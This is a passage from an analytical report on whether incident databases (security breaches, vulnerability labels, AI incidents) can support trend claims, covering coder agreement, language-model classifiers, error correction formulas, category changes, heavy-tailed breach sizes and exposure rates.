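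Cohen's kappa works for two coders who have both labelled every incident. Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two coders or when a coder has skipped some incidents. Alpha also suits ordered categories, such as levels of severity.

With any of these measures, the coders must finish labelling before they discuss the incidents. If they talk first, they may agree because one persuaded the other, and the result won't predict how a third person would label the incidents using only the written definitions.

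### Agreement in security data

Security researchers have tested agreement between analysts most thoroughly on the severity of software flaws. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. One question is whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or needs local access to the machine.

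In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, around 70% chose network access and 30% chose local access. For one in Adobe Acrobat, which an attacker could exploit through a malicious PDF, around 60% chose local access and 40% chose network. Under the official guidance, the right answer is network for Chrome and local for Acrobat, but participants who chose the other answer had sensible reasons. The PDF, for example, usually arrives over the internet, even though it does its damage when someone opens it on their own computer.

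Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person gave several ratings, so the share of ratings that changed may be lower. Even so, using a single coder doesn't guarantee consistent data.

More experience or training might not solve this. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the questions than with the evaluators' work experience or knowledge of the guidance, though 30% of participants had never read the guidance. The results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole, because the researchers chose questions that experts had called difficult. But a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, which chose flaws mostly at random, also found substantial disagreement. According to Wunder and colleagues, it reported that 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the official scores in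 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

Severity isn't a cause, but the NVD also labels the type of weakness behind each flaw, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue. The software company Red Hat uses the same catalogue to label flaws in its own products. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compared the flaws both had labelled and found that the labels differed for 44.3%.

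Many such differences are less serious than they sound. The NVD labelled one flaw as writing data outside the memory set aside for it, while Red Hat used a broader label for mishandling the limits of memory. Both labels can be right, but percent agreement counts them as a complete mismatch, just as it would if one label were for a memory error and the other for a missing password.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, separated the two situations. They built a tool from language models that reads a flaw's description, its code and the eventual fix, chooses a label, and then judges whether the NVD's label is defensible. They ran it on 15,556 flaws in open-source software:

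| The NVD's label | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Same as the tool's | 49.70% |
| Different, but the two overlap | 25.01% |
| Different, but defensible | 6.36% |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 3.63% |

The remaining 15% or so are presumably the tool's own mistakes, which would fit its score of 85 out of 100 on flaws that people had carefully labelled. The researchers checked the 564 flaws in the last row by hand and confirmed 434 errors, just under 3% of the total.

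A common error was to label the consequence instead of the cause. In one case, a program encrypted messages with random values that could repeat, which would let an attacker recover a secret key. The NVD labelled this "exposure of sensitive information", but the weakness was the reuse of those values. Descriptions tend to emphasise what an attacker can achieve, so a coder who reads only the description will often make this mistake.

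Labels that contradict the evidence also rose from roughly 1–3% of flaws in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% from 2021 on. They were no rarer among the most severe flaws. Label quality varied most with the organisation that registered the flaw, so a change in who does the labelling can change the data on causes even when developers make the same mistakes.

### How Verizon checks VERIS codes

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often two VERIS coders agree on the same incident, although Verizon bases its annual breach figures on their work. Verizon relies on instruction and review instead. In the public VERIS Community Database, experienced staff check new volunteers' records and give them feedback until they have learned the details of the coding.

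Software also checks each batch of records against validation rules. The VCDB guidelines require each record to be internally consistent, so a record that lists malware as an action must also list a loss of integrity. Such rules can catch contradictions, but they can't detect that a coder has recorded a deliberate leak as a mistake if every other field is filled in to match.

Having a second person review the coding is better than relying on one coder, but it doesn't measure agreement. The reviewer sees the first coder's answer and may accept it even when they would have chosen a different one on their own. To test agreement, both people would have to start from the same source documents, and the second would have to code them without seeing the first coder's answer.

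According to Verizon's *2023 Data Breach Investigations Report*, its own investigators and some partners record cases directly in VERIS, while other partners supply data in their own format for conversion. An error in a conversion rule affects every case the rule covers. Suppose a partner's "unauthorised access" category includes both hackers and curious employees, and the rule converts all of it to Hacking. The records would be consistent, but the cases involving curious employees would be misclassified.

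### Agreement on AI incidents

Several recent studies report agreement between people coding AI incidents. Wang and colleagues tested it on their set of incidents involving AI agents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers systems that combine several AI components, and *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies failures of language-model applications. MIT's researchers asked two reviewers to rate incidents for the AI Incident Tracker.

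| Study | What the coders judged | Incidents coded twice | Who coded them | When agreement was measured | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include an incident | 50 of 950 | Two of the researchers | Before discussion | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Which of 12 failure modes applied | 139 of 695 | The same two | Before discussion | 0.74 to 0.93, by mode |
| Paul and Nandy | Which of 23 failure modes applied | All 150 | Two researchers | After two rounds of reconciliation | 0.84 |
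| Bajaj | Which of six failure classes applied | 20 of 50 | Bajaj and an outside engineer | Before discussion | 1.00 |
| MIT | How severe the harm was | 10 (100 ratings) | Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds | Before discussion | 0.31 (weighted) |

The kappa of 0.85 in the first row measures how well Wang and colleagues agreed on which incidents belonged in their study, which has little bearing on whether they agreed about causes. Their second test is more relevant, and it is one of the better ones because the two researchers independently coded the same fifth of the incidents. But they had already spent more than sixteen rounds refining the categories, so their agreement doesn't show how well a newcomer would do with the written definitions alone. Some categories are also rare. "Limited visibility", in which users can't tell what an agent is doing, applied to 38 of the 695 incidents,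 so the double-coded set probably included only about eight.

Paul and Nandy's 0.84 is harder to interpret because they had reconciled their codes twice before reaching it. Coders who discuss their disagreements normally end up agreeing more, whether or not the categories are clear. Paul and Nandy also had unusually good material, since they accepted only incidents with a documented root cause analysis. Coders working from a newspaper story would have to infer much of what Paul and Nandy could look up.

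Bajaj's design avoids several of these problems. The outside engineer saw only the class definitions and incident descriptions, not Bajaj's labels. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a related paper that the study cites. But 20 incidents is a small sample. Two coders who disagree on one incident in seven in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

The two coders also agreed on some debatable choices. When a language model invented legal citations or advice, both filed the incident under safety and compliance because of the legal consequences, although the mechanism was fabrication. Nong and colleagues count the same practice, classifying by consequence instead of cause, as an error in the NVD.

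MIT's much lower figure is for severity, which may be harder to judge than a type of failure. It is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a similar difficulty. Three of its authors applied their own taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases and disagreed most about harm. Two had much less background in that area than the third, and the authors concluded that coders needed guidelines.

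Some disagreements come from the events themselves. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some parents lost custody of their children. One careful coder could date the incident to the first wrongful accusation and another to the year the scandal became public, so its place on a chart of incidents by year would depend on the coder.

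Two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car might have different causes, such as sudden braking on a motorway and a misread stop sign. News reports often lack the technical details needed to tell these causes apart, so two coders who give both crashes the same cause may be making the same guess.

CSET's annotators could answer "maybe" to some questions when the evidence was unclear, for example when they couldn't tell whether a system used AI or ordinary automation. Two coders who both answer "maybe" count as agreeing in the statistics, even though neither has classified the incident. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for an individual annotator's labels, which is good practice because a merged label hides any disagreement.

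### Language models as coders

A language model does the coding in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised them, identified the harms and chose the categories for risk and cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured information from the first call. Mylius kept the original reports out of the second call because journalists' commentary had contributed to mistakes.

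A drawback of this separation is that an injury the model misses in the first call can't affect the severity rating in the second. The software stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can check why the model chose a label. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

MIT ran a more formal test in 2026 with two reviewers and eight language models. The reviewers read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident independently, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each field. MIT compared the models' answers with these agreed answers.

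The two human reviewers agreed least on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. The models did worst on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on this field less often than chance would predict. The two humans reached 0.56 on the same field, so vague reports alone don't explain the models' trouble.

MIT responded by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their wrong answers and suggest clearer instructions. With all five of its suggestions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans in every field. But MIT developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents that it used to test them, so they may partly fit the quirks of those cases. MIT plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check this. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according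 to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

MIT describes the models' agreement with the experts' consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. This comparison favours the models. Suppose two experts agree on six of ten incidents, and the consensus matches each of them on two of the other four. Each expert then matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven would beat the "human baseline" of six but do worse than either expert. A fairer test would compare the models with a consensus from experts who weren't part of the baseline.

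The causal field, which covers entity, intent and timing, was the easiest for the models, and all eight comfortably exceeded the human baseline. However, MIT scored this field by exact matches, which don't correct for chance, and timing accounts for a third of the score. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classified only 2% of incidents as happening before deployment, so a program that always answered "post-deployment" would match 98% of those labels. Intent is a much better test, because always answering "intentional" would match only 51% of the labels. MIT could report the intent score separately.

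Other comparisons between models and people have given mixed results:

- For the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, well below their agreement with one another. The authors recommended using language models only to support human coders. The models available in 2024 were much weaker than today's.
- *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used language models to find incidents in which people had relied too heavily on AI. One of the authors coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes, and the kappa was 0.53.
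- *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which work tasks an incident involved. Its kappa against two researchers' consensus was 0.76, but the researchers had judged whether they agreed with the model's answers, so they saw those answers first. People often accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

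### When coders share an error

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If both relied on the Equifax chief executive's testimony, for example, they could have a high kappa and the same wrong answer. Most coders of AI incidents work from the same news stories, so they will tend to repeat the mistakes in those stories.

Using several language models doesn't necessarily help. *HALLMARK* (2026) found this in a related task, using a benchmark for tools that check whether references are real. Three models from different companies judged 80 references known to be fabricated and 52 real papers that the benchmark had at first wrongly listed as fabricated. The majority verdict was correct for 97.5% of the fabricated references but only 32.7% of the real papers, so it would have repeated most of the benchmark's original errors. Only a check against publication databases revealed those errors.

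MIT also tested whether a model gives the same answer when run repeatedly on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Low consistency means the labels depend partly on luck, but a highly consistent model can still repeat the same mistakes.

To measure accuracy, researchers need labels they have good reason to trust. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 of the incidents, giving a first answer before seeing the models' votes and a final one afterwards. The votes could therefore have influenced the labels used to measure accuracy.

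The models' precision, the share of incidents given a label that belong under it, varied widely between categories. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a model's input, and 13% for weaknesses in the databases that AI systems search by meaning. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. The models had trouble telling apart neighbouring categories with similar definitions, much as the humans did with CVSS.

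All 323 checks made specifically to measure precision came from security databases. None came from the 342 AIAAIC incidents, which cover matters such as discrimination and deepfakes and are written in the language of news reports. The precision figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would code a database like AIID.

### What coding errors do to a share

The effect of coding errors on a category's share depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the proportion of incidents belonging to the category that the coder puts there. Specificity is the proportion of all other incidents that the coder correctly leaves out. Together they give:

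observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the formula counts the correct labels and the second counts the false ones. Suppose that misuse makes up 20% of incidents in two successive years, and that coders catch 80% of it in both. In the first year, specificity is 90%, but in the second, a new coder or a change in a model's instructions lowers it to 80%:

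| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of misuse | 20% | 20% |
| Misuse correctly labelled | 20% × 80% = 16% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| Other incidents labelled as misuse | 80% × 10% = 8% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| Observed share | 24% | 32% |

The recorded share of misuse rises by a third, although misuse is no more common. The same drop in specificity would have mattered less if misuse had made up most incidents, because coders would have had fewer other incidents to mislabel as misuse.

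Coding errors distort rare categories most. If a category makes up only 2% of incidents, a coder with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will assign it to 11.4% of all incidents. Only about one in seven of those labels will be correct, which is close to the worst result Lambros and Wilson found. Most of the incidents in a chart of rare causes can therefore be mislabeled even when the coder is right about nine incidents in ten.

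Stable errors can distort a trend too, by making it look smaller. In the study of overreliance, the person and the models each identified 37 cases among the 100 incidents, but only 26 were the same. Treating the person's labels as correct, the models missed 11 cases and wrongly added 11, and the errors cancelled out exactly. (The published description mentions 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance, which doesn't fit the 37, so these figures serve better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

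The errors cancel out only at that share. With the models' sensitivity of about 70% and specificity of about 83%, a category that grew from 10% of incidents to 60% would appear to grow from 23% to 49%, which is about half the real increase.

An analyst who knows both rates can reverse the formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second year of the misuse example, this gives (0.32 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.80 − 1), which recovers the true 20%. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction. They adjust each category's count for the models' errors and give a range of plausible values, which is very wide where they have few checks.

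The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. Suppose someone checks 100 incidents that aren't misuse and finds that the coder classified 80 of them correctly. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Within that range, if sensitivity is exactly 80%, an observed share of 32% corresponds to a true share anywhere from 8% to 29%.

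## Telling a real trend from a change in the records

In Verizon's 2025 breach report, stolen and guessed passwords were the most common way into an organisation. A year later they were third, behind software flaws and phishing, and their share had dropped from 22% to 13%. Verizon's analysts had also changed the list of entry methods, so the drop may not mean that logins had become safer.

### Bridging a change of categories

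The analysts had added Pretexting to the list, a category for attackers who use an invented story to talk someone into helping, often over the phone. Suppose a caller poses as an employee, persuades the help desk to reset a password and then logs in with it. A coder using the old list would probably have filed this under credential abuse, but on the new list it goes under Pretexting because the phone call came before the login.

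Verizon also reported that credential abuse would have had a 16% share without the new category. On that basis, its share fell by six percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. The headline figures show a fall of nine points, or 41%, so the new category accounts for a third of the reported fall.

The 16% is a bridging figure, meaning one calculated for the new period under the old rules. Only Verizon could have produced it, because outsiders can't see the cases. Without it, readers would have had to either ignore the change in the list or abandon the comparison.

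A bridging figure corrects only for the change of categories. Excluding errors and insider Misuse, Verizon had about 9,900 breaches in the 2025 edition and about 20,000 in the 2026 edition, partly because it had more contributors and collected more data in bulk. Credential abuse was thus the first step in roughly 2,200 breaches in the earlier edition and 2,600 in the later one (3,200 under the old categories). Its share fell because breaches that began in other ways grew faster, so these figures don't show that criminals used stolen passwords less.

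Health statisticians have built bridging into their routine. When the World Health Organization revises its classification of diseases, national statistics offices take a set of death certificates and code each one twice, under the old rules and the new. Dividing the new count for a cause by the old count gives a comparability ratio. The United States moved to the tenth revision in 1999, and Robert Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics calculated the ratios from deaths that had occurred in 1996. Two causes show what the ratios can do:

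| Cause of death | 1998, old rules | Comparability ratio | 1998, converted to new rules | 1999, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 91,900 | 0.698 | 64,100 | 63,700 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 22,700 | 1.554 | 35,300 | 44,500 |

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by almost a third in a year. Nearly all of that drop came from new coding rules, under which coders more often treated pneumonia as the result of another illness. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease nearly doubled, and the new rules account for a little over half of that rise. The rest needs another explanation, such as more deaths from the disease or doctors naming it more often.

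MIT plans to make a similar change to its AI Incident Tracker by replacing the language model that classifies incidents, revising its instructions, and reclassifying every report in AIID. Redoing all the years at once is better than switching models partway through, because the labels for every year will then come from the same model and instructions. It will also change figures that people have already quoted. If MIT published the old and new labels side by side, anyone could calculate a comparability ratio for each category.

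### Ten years of breaches without a trend

In 2014 the security company Symantec reported that the number of records exposed in breaches had risen by 493% in a year. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, asked whether such increases were evidence of a trend. They took the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's chronology from January 2005 to September 2015 and kept the 2,253 breaches that had a count of exposed records. They sorted these into malicious breaches, such as hacking and insider theft, and negligent ones, such as lost laptops and accidental disclosures.

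Breach sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. The largest breach in the chronology exposed 130 million card numbers, about 41,000 times as many records as the median malicious breach, which exposed 3,141. A single breach that large can greatly raise the average size.

A hypothetical country has 100 breaches every year. Ninety-nine of them expose 1,000 records each. The other usually exposes 100,000, but has a one-in-five chance each year of exposing 50 million. The total is 199,000 records in an ordinary year and about 50 million in a bad one, roughly 250 times as many, although the risk never changes. An analyst who compared an ordinary year with the bad year after it would report a surge in data theft.

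Symantec's figure included one breach that early reports put at 200 million records and later reports put at 3.1 million. Correcting the count for that breach alone cut the increase from 493% to 282%.

Edwards and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the typical size of a breach, or the number per day, could stay level, rise or fall in a straight line, or follow a curve. More flexible versions always fit past data at least as well, so they compared the versions using the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The level version scored best for both size and frequency, in both malicious and negligent breaches. It also scored best for breaches of 500,000 records or more.

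This is good evidence against a dramatic increase, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The penalty for each extra parameter is the logarithm of the number of data points, or about 6.7 for the sizes of the 781 malicious breaches. A standard significance test at the 5% level requires an improvement of only 3.8 for a sloping line, so a gentle slope could pass that test and still be rejected in favor of the level version.

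The researchers then used their trendless model to simulate 10,000 ten-year histories. They report that the number of records rose by at least 282% from one year to the next 17.6% of the time. So even an increase as large as the corrected Symantec figure would happen by chance about once every six years.

They also report that the *number* of breaches rose by 62%, another of Symantec's figures, in 14% of the steps. This is hard to reconcile with their published rates, which amount to about 206 breaches a year. If each day is independent, as the model assumes, nearly all yearly totals should fall between about 170 and 240, and a 62% rise should almost never happen. Heavy tails are a good reason to distrust totals of exposed records, but they don't make breach counts vary nearly as much.

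### Why later studies disagreed

Three studies of US breaches seem to reach three different conclusions:

| Study | Period | What they counted | Finding on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | 2005 to 2015 | Malicious and negligent breaches | No trend |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 2005 to 2017 | Breaches of more than 10,000 records, by type | Hacks rose |
| Avanzi and colleagues | Up to 2021 | Breaches under constant state rules, corrected for delay | Stable until 2020, then higher |

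*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) combined the Clearinghouse's chronology with another public database. It found that hacks of more than 10,000 records had grown by 8% a year and hacks of more than a million by 19% a year. At those rates, hacks of more than 10,000 records nearly triple in thirteen years, and those of more than a million grow roughly tenfold. But the paper found no trend in breaches of all types above 50,000 records, which agrees with the earlier study.

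The choice of categories probably explains much of the disagreement. Of the 781 breaches that Edwards and colleagues called malicious, 469 were hacks and 282 were the work of insiders, so a rise in hacking could have been offset by a fall in insider theft. Their negligent group also includes thefts, since 958 of its 1,412 breaches come from the Clearinghouse's categories that mix lost items with stolen ones. A study that pools causes can correctly find no overall trend and still miss a change in every cause.

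Edwards and colleagues' data ends in 2015, so it can't conflict with a rise that began in 2020. Avanzi and colleagues point out that all the large breach collections gained sources over time and drew on a press that was increasingly attentive to breaches, and that either change alone can increase the number of recorded breaches.

Wheatley and colleagues address that problem by studying only large breaches, which are hard to keep quiet. Yet Uber, their own example, concealed the theft of data on 57 million people for a year. A size threshold also makes the count depend on how much data companies hold, and they held far more in 2017 than in 2005. A break-in that once exposed 300,000 records might later have exposed two million, so the number of hacks above a million records would grow even if hackers got into no more companies than before. That is still a real deterioration for people whose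 data leaked, but it does not mean hackers succeed more often.

### Are AI incidents becoming more common?

The most widely quoted figure on AI incidents comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It counts 362 incidents in AIID for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024.

The 233 for 2024 appears to be an old number. RockCyber, a security consultancy, notes that the previous year's edition gave the same figure. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart based on that earlier edition, warns that counts for past years keep changing. For example, AIID's editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Atherton's list dates seven of them to 2024 and five to earlier years.

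Reusing the old figure may have made the comparison fairer. If each count dates from shortly after the year ended, reports for both years had about the same time to come in. An updated 2024 count would include one more year of late additions than the 2025 count.

Changes in how much the editors add are a bigger problem. They added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July. Harmful events may have risen by about a third in that last period, or the editors may have had more time to add incidents.

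Stanford HAI also cites the OECD monitor, whose monthly count of incidents reached 435 in January 2026, and concludes that both databases show a sharp increase. AIID uses human editors and the OECD monitor uses language models, so a change in AIID's editing can't explain the OECD's rise. But both depend on the news, so greater press interest in AI harm would raise both counts.

The OECD (2025) partly corrects for growing press coverage of AI by noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this can overcorrect. If newspapers doubled their stories about AI harm and tripled their stories about AI investment, the share could fall even if every additional harm story described a real event.

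The same Stanford report includes a survey that doesn't depend on press coverage. McKinsey, the consulting firm, asked organisations outside China whether they had experienced an AI incident, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. The affected organisations averaged about four incidents each in both years, taking the midpoint of each range in the survey and counting "ten or more" as ten. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes an increase in the number of incidents, because the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Over the same period, the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%, and the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%.

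The survey relies on managers, who may not hear about incidents, may define them differently or may prefer not to admit to them. It would also miss most deepfake scams, because their victims are usually private individuals. The survey and the public record can therefore both be right. The public record of AI harm is clearly growing, and some of that growth probably reflects a real increase in harm, but the survey shows no sign that a larger share of organisations is having incidents.

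### Is misuse taking over?

According to the overview page of MIT's tracker, malicious actors account for 35% of all classified incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious-actor category, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker, also reports that the share of incidents of this kind rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell.

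One way to test the claim is to calculate how much the recording of incidents would have to change to produce the same rise. A 35% share means about 0.54 malicious incidents for each incident of any other kind, and a 57% share means about 1.33. If the real mix had stayed the same, malicious incidents would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to be recorded, relative to all others. The true factor is somewhat higher because the 35% includes 2025. This is a large shift, but smaller than the one in Australia when breach notification became compulsory.

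Some of the shift could come from where the editors look. From February to April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake videos, so a search like this will mostly find misuse. Of the 22 scams involving fake media that AIID added in those months, nine were from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Without those nine, scams would have been the second most common type of harm in that batch instead of the most common.

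These additions weaken MIT's trend. At least seven of the nine scams happened in 2023 or 2024, so adding them raises the share of misuse in the earlier years and makes the rise in 2025 smaller. A search for recent scams would have had the opposite effect. Figures for past years in such a database can change, so an analyst who wants to repeat a calculation needs to know which version of the data it used.

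The way editors group events also affects the balance. In the three months to January 2026, Atherton lists five separate incidents in which scammers used Elon Musk's name or likeness, but only one for at least 19 occasions on which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses. If each occasion were counted separately, the Waymo failures would outnumber the Musk scams. Grouping can also lower the count of scams, since another single incident covers fake investment advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedes.

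MIT's domains also overlap, and the language model has to choose one per incident. Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination incidents fell in 2025 as other kinds rose. Some of the rise in the malicious actors domain may therefore come from incidents that could also have been classed as misinformation. The same software labelled every year, so a change of coder can't explain the trend, but the software could still make more errors on new kinds of incident than on old ones.

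Despite these problems, the claim is right that deepfake fraud has grown a great deal since 2021. The recorded increase is large, has continued for several years, and has an obvious cause. Tools that generate convincing video, voices and images became cheap and widely available after 2022, and the repository attributes around half of all reported incidents to systems of this kind.

Misuse is easier to spot from outside than failure, so nobody knows the real proportions, and the data can't support the claim that most AI incidents are now misuse. The shrinking share of failures also doesn't mean there are fewer failures. If 43% of the 362 incidents in 2025 had no malicious actor, that is about 156 incidents, more than AIID's total for all incidents in any year before 2022.

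### Incidents per use

Even a perfect count of incidents would leave open whether AI systems were becoming safer, because people also use them far more than they did. The number of incidents equals the amount of use multiplied by the rate at which use leads to harm. Statisticians call the amount of use the exposure. In this invented example, an AI service grows quickly:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
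| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Tasks | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per million users | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of incidents can double while the risk per user stays the same and the risk per task halves. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of incidents, a parent deciding whether a child should have an account needs the risk per user, and an engineer checking whether the new version works better needs the risk per task.

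A count can rise while the rate falls. In Verizon's 2026 data on software flaws that criminals are known to exploit, organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of a flaw before the US government listed that flaw as exploited, 30% more than the year before. But the share fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%, because the total number of instances grew by almost 80%.

The available measures of exposure for AI are crude. According to HaystackID, a legal data company that summarised the Stanford report, generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of surveyed firms had adopted AI. These figures measure how many people and firms use AI, but give little indication of how much each one uses it. They will also soon stop rising because they can't go above 100%, while the number of tasks can keep growing for years. AI companies could count tasks from their own logs, but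 nobody publishes those counts in a form that can be matched to the incidents in a public database.

Verizon found that unapproved AI use rose fourfold in a year as a share of insiders' non-malicious policy violations. Over the same year, the proportion of employees who regularly used AI on company devices, with or without approval, tripled from 15% to 45%. If the total number of policy violations and the number of employees stayed about the same, AI violations per regular AI user rose by about a third, which is much less alarming.

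Self-driving cars have the best data. Waymo publishes the total distance its cars have covered without a human driver, which grew from about 57 million miles by January 2025 to about 127 million by that September. The cars drove further in those eight months than in all the years before, so Waymo incidents should have increased even if the cars were getting safer. Crashes per million miles is a sensible measure because every mile brings some chance of a crash.

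The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the cause. For failures, it is usually the number of tasks or miles. For attacks, it is closer to the number of AI systems an attacker can reach. Misuse is harder because the people at risk often aren't users. Someone who loses her savings to a cloned voice may never have opened an AI product, so dividing voice-cloning scams by the number of people who use voice software for harmless purposes would not measure her risk. Scams per million inhabitants would be more useful. The share of all fraud that involves AI would also be useful, because it would show whether criminals had found new victims or were only using new tools.

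The number of people harmed can also grow while the rate of harm falls, and hospitals, police forces and insurers have to deal with the total. By US government figures, about 13,000 people died on American roads in 1921, or 24 for every 100 million miles driven. In 1972, the rate was down to about 4, but Americans drove so much more that about 55,000 people died.

A company can also lower its incident rate without preventing any harm. If it adds a chatbot to a search page and the chatbot answers a billion trivial questions, incidents per task will fall sharply, but the people who ask it for medical advice will be no safer. Exposure figures are most useful when they cover the same kind of task as the incidents.

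### Designs that can support a trend

Researchers can rule out many false trends by deciding in advance what will stay the same. The simplest way is to keep the same sources. Public health agencies do this when they ask the same clinics to report every case of influenza each winter, so a rise can't come from new clinics joining. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, who built the first version of MIT's tracker, is working with AIID on ways to borrow from disease surveillance. Verizon could publish a second set of percentages using only contributors who supplied cases every year. For AI incidents, a team could search the same fifty news outlets in the same languages with the same terms every month, and exclude anything found in other ways from the trend.

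A fixed list won't remove every change in coverage, since the same fifty outlets may assign more reporters to AI. It also goes out of date as outlets close and people invent new words for new kinds of harm. When the list has to change, running the old and new lists side by side for a year would show how much the switch itself changes the count.

A second design counts only incidents serious enough that nearly all of them become known. Deaths suit this design in countries where the authorities investigate them, though somebody still has to notice the AI system's role. Such incidents are few, so if deaths linked to chatbots went from 10 one year to 15 the next, chance alone could easily explain the difference. The worst incidents may also have different causes from ordinary ones, so researchers can't infer a trend in wrongful fines from a trend in deaths. They should also count serious incidents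 rather than add up the money lost or the people affected, because these totals are heavy-tailed and one huge case could outweigh all the others.

Changes in the coding call for a different remedy. Researchers can draw a random sample of incidents from each year, shuffle them, remove the dates and existing labels, and have the same people code them all under one set of definitions. Hiding the year matters because a coder who expects misuse to be rising may resolve doubtful recent cases that way. (It won't work perfectly, since an article that mentions ChatGPT can't be from 2019.)

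Such a sample needn't be very large. With 200 incidents from each period, a difference between 35% and 57% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 30 from each, the margin would be about 25 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The OECD monitor would be convenient to check this way because the OECD publishes a short machine-written reason for each label, which reviewers can use to see where the software went wrong. But they should read that reason only after choosing their own label.

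Analysts need to correct separately for reporting delays, because they can mistake faster reporting for more breaches. In the second database that Wheatley and colleagues used, events submitted before 2010 had happened about 550 days earlier on average. By late 2012, the average delay was 190 days and the median was 49. Database maintainers can guard against this mistake by saving a copy of the records on the same date each year. Researchers can then compare the 2025 incidents recorded by the end of 2026 with the 2024 incidents recorded by the end of 2025. They can also use the dates of entry to check whether reports of each cause have been arriving faster.

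New reporting laws will disrupt any data series, however carefully built, but the disruption can be informative. Both Edwards and colleagues and Wheatley and colleagues suggest looking for a jump in recorded breaches when a reporting law takes effect. If the count jumps on that date and the old trend then continues from the higher level, that would point to more reporting rather than more breaches. Researchers could do the same for AI incidents when New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, using states without such a law as the comparison. They would need the state's figures and their own counts from before the law took effect.

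## What an AI incident record should contain

No existing AI incident form collects everything an analyst needs to distinguish a change in causes from a change in the records. The design below is new, but most of its parts come from four earlier proposals.

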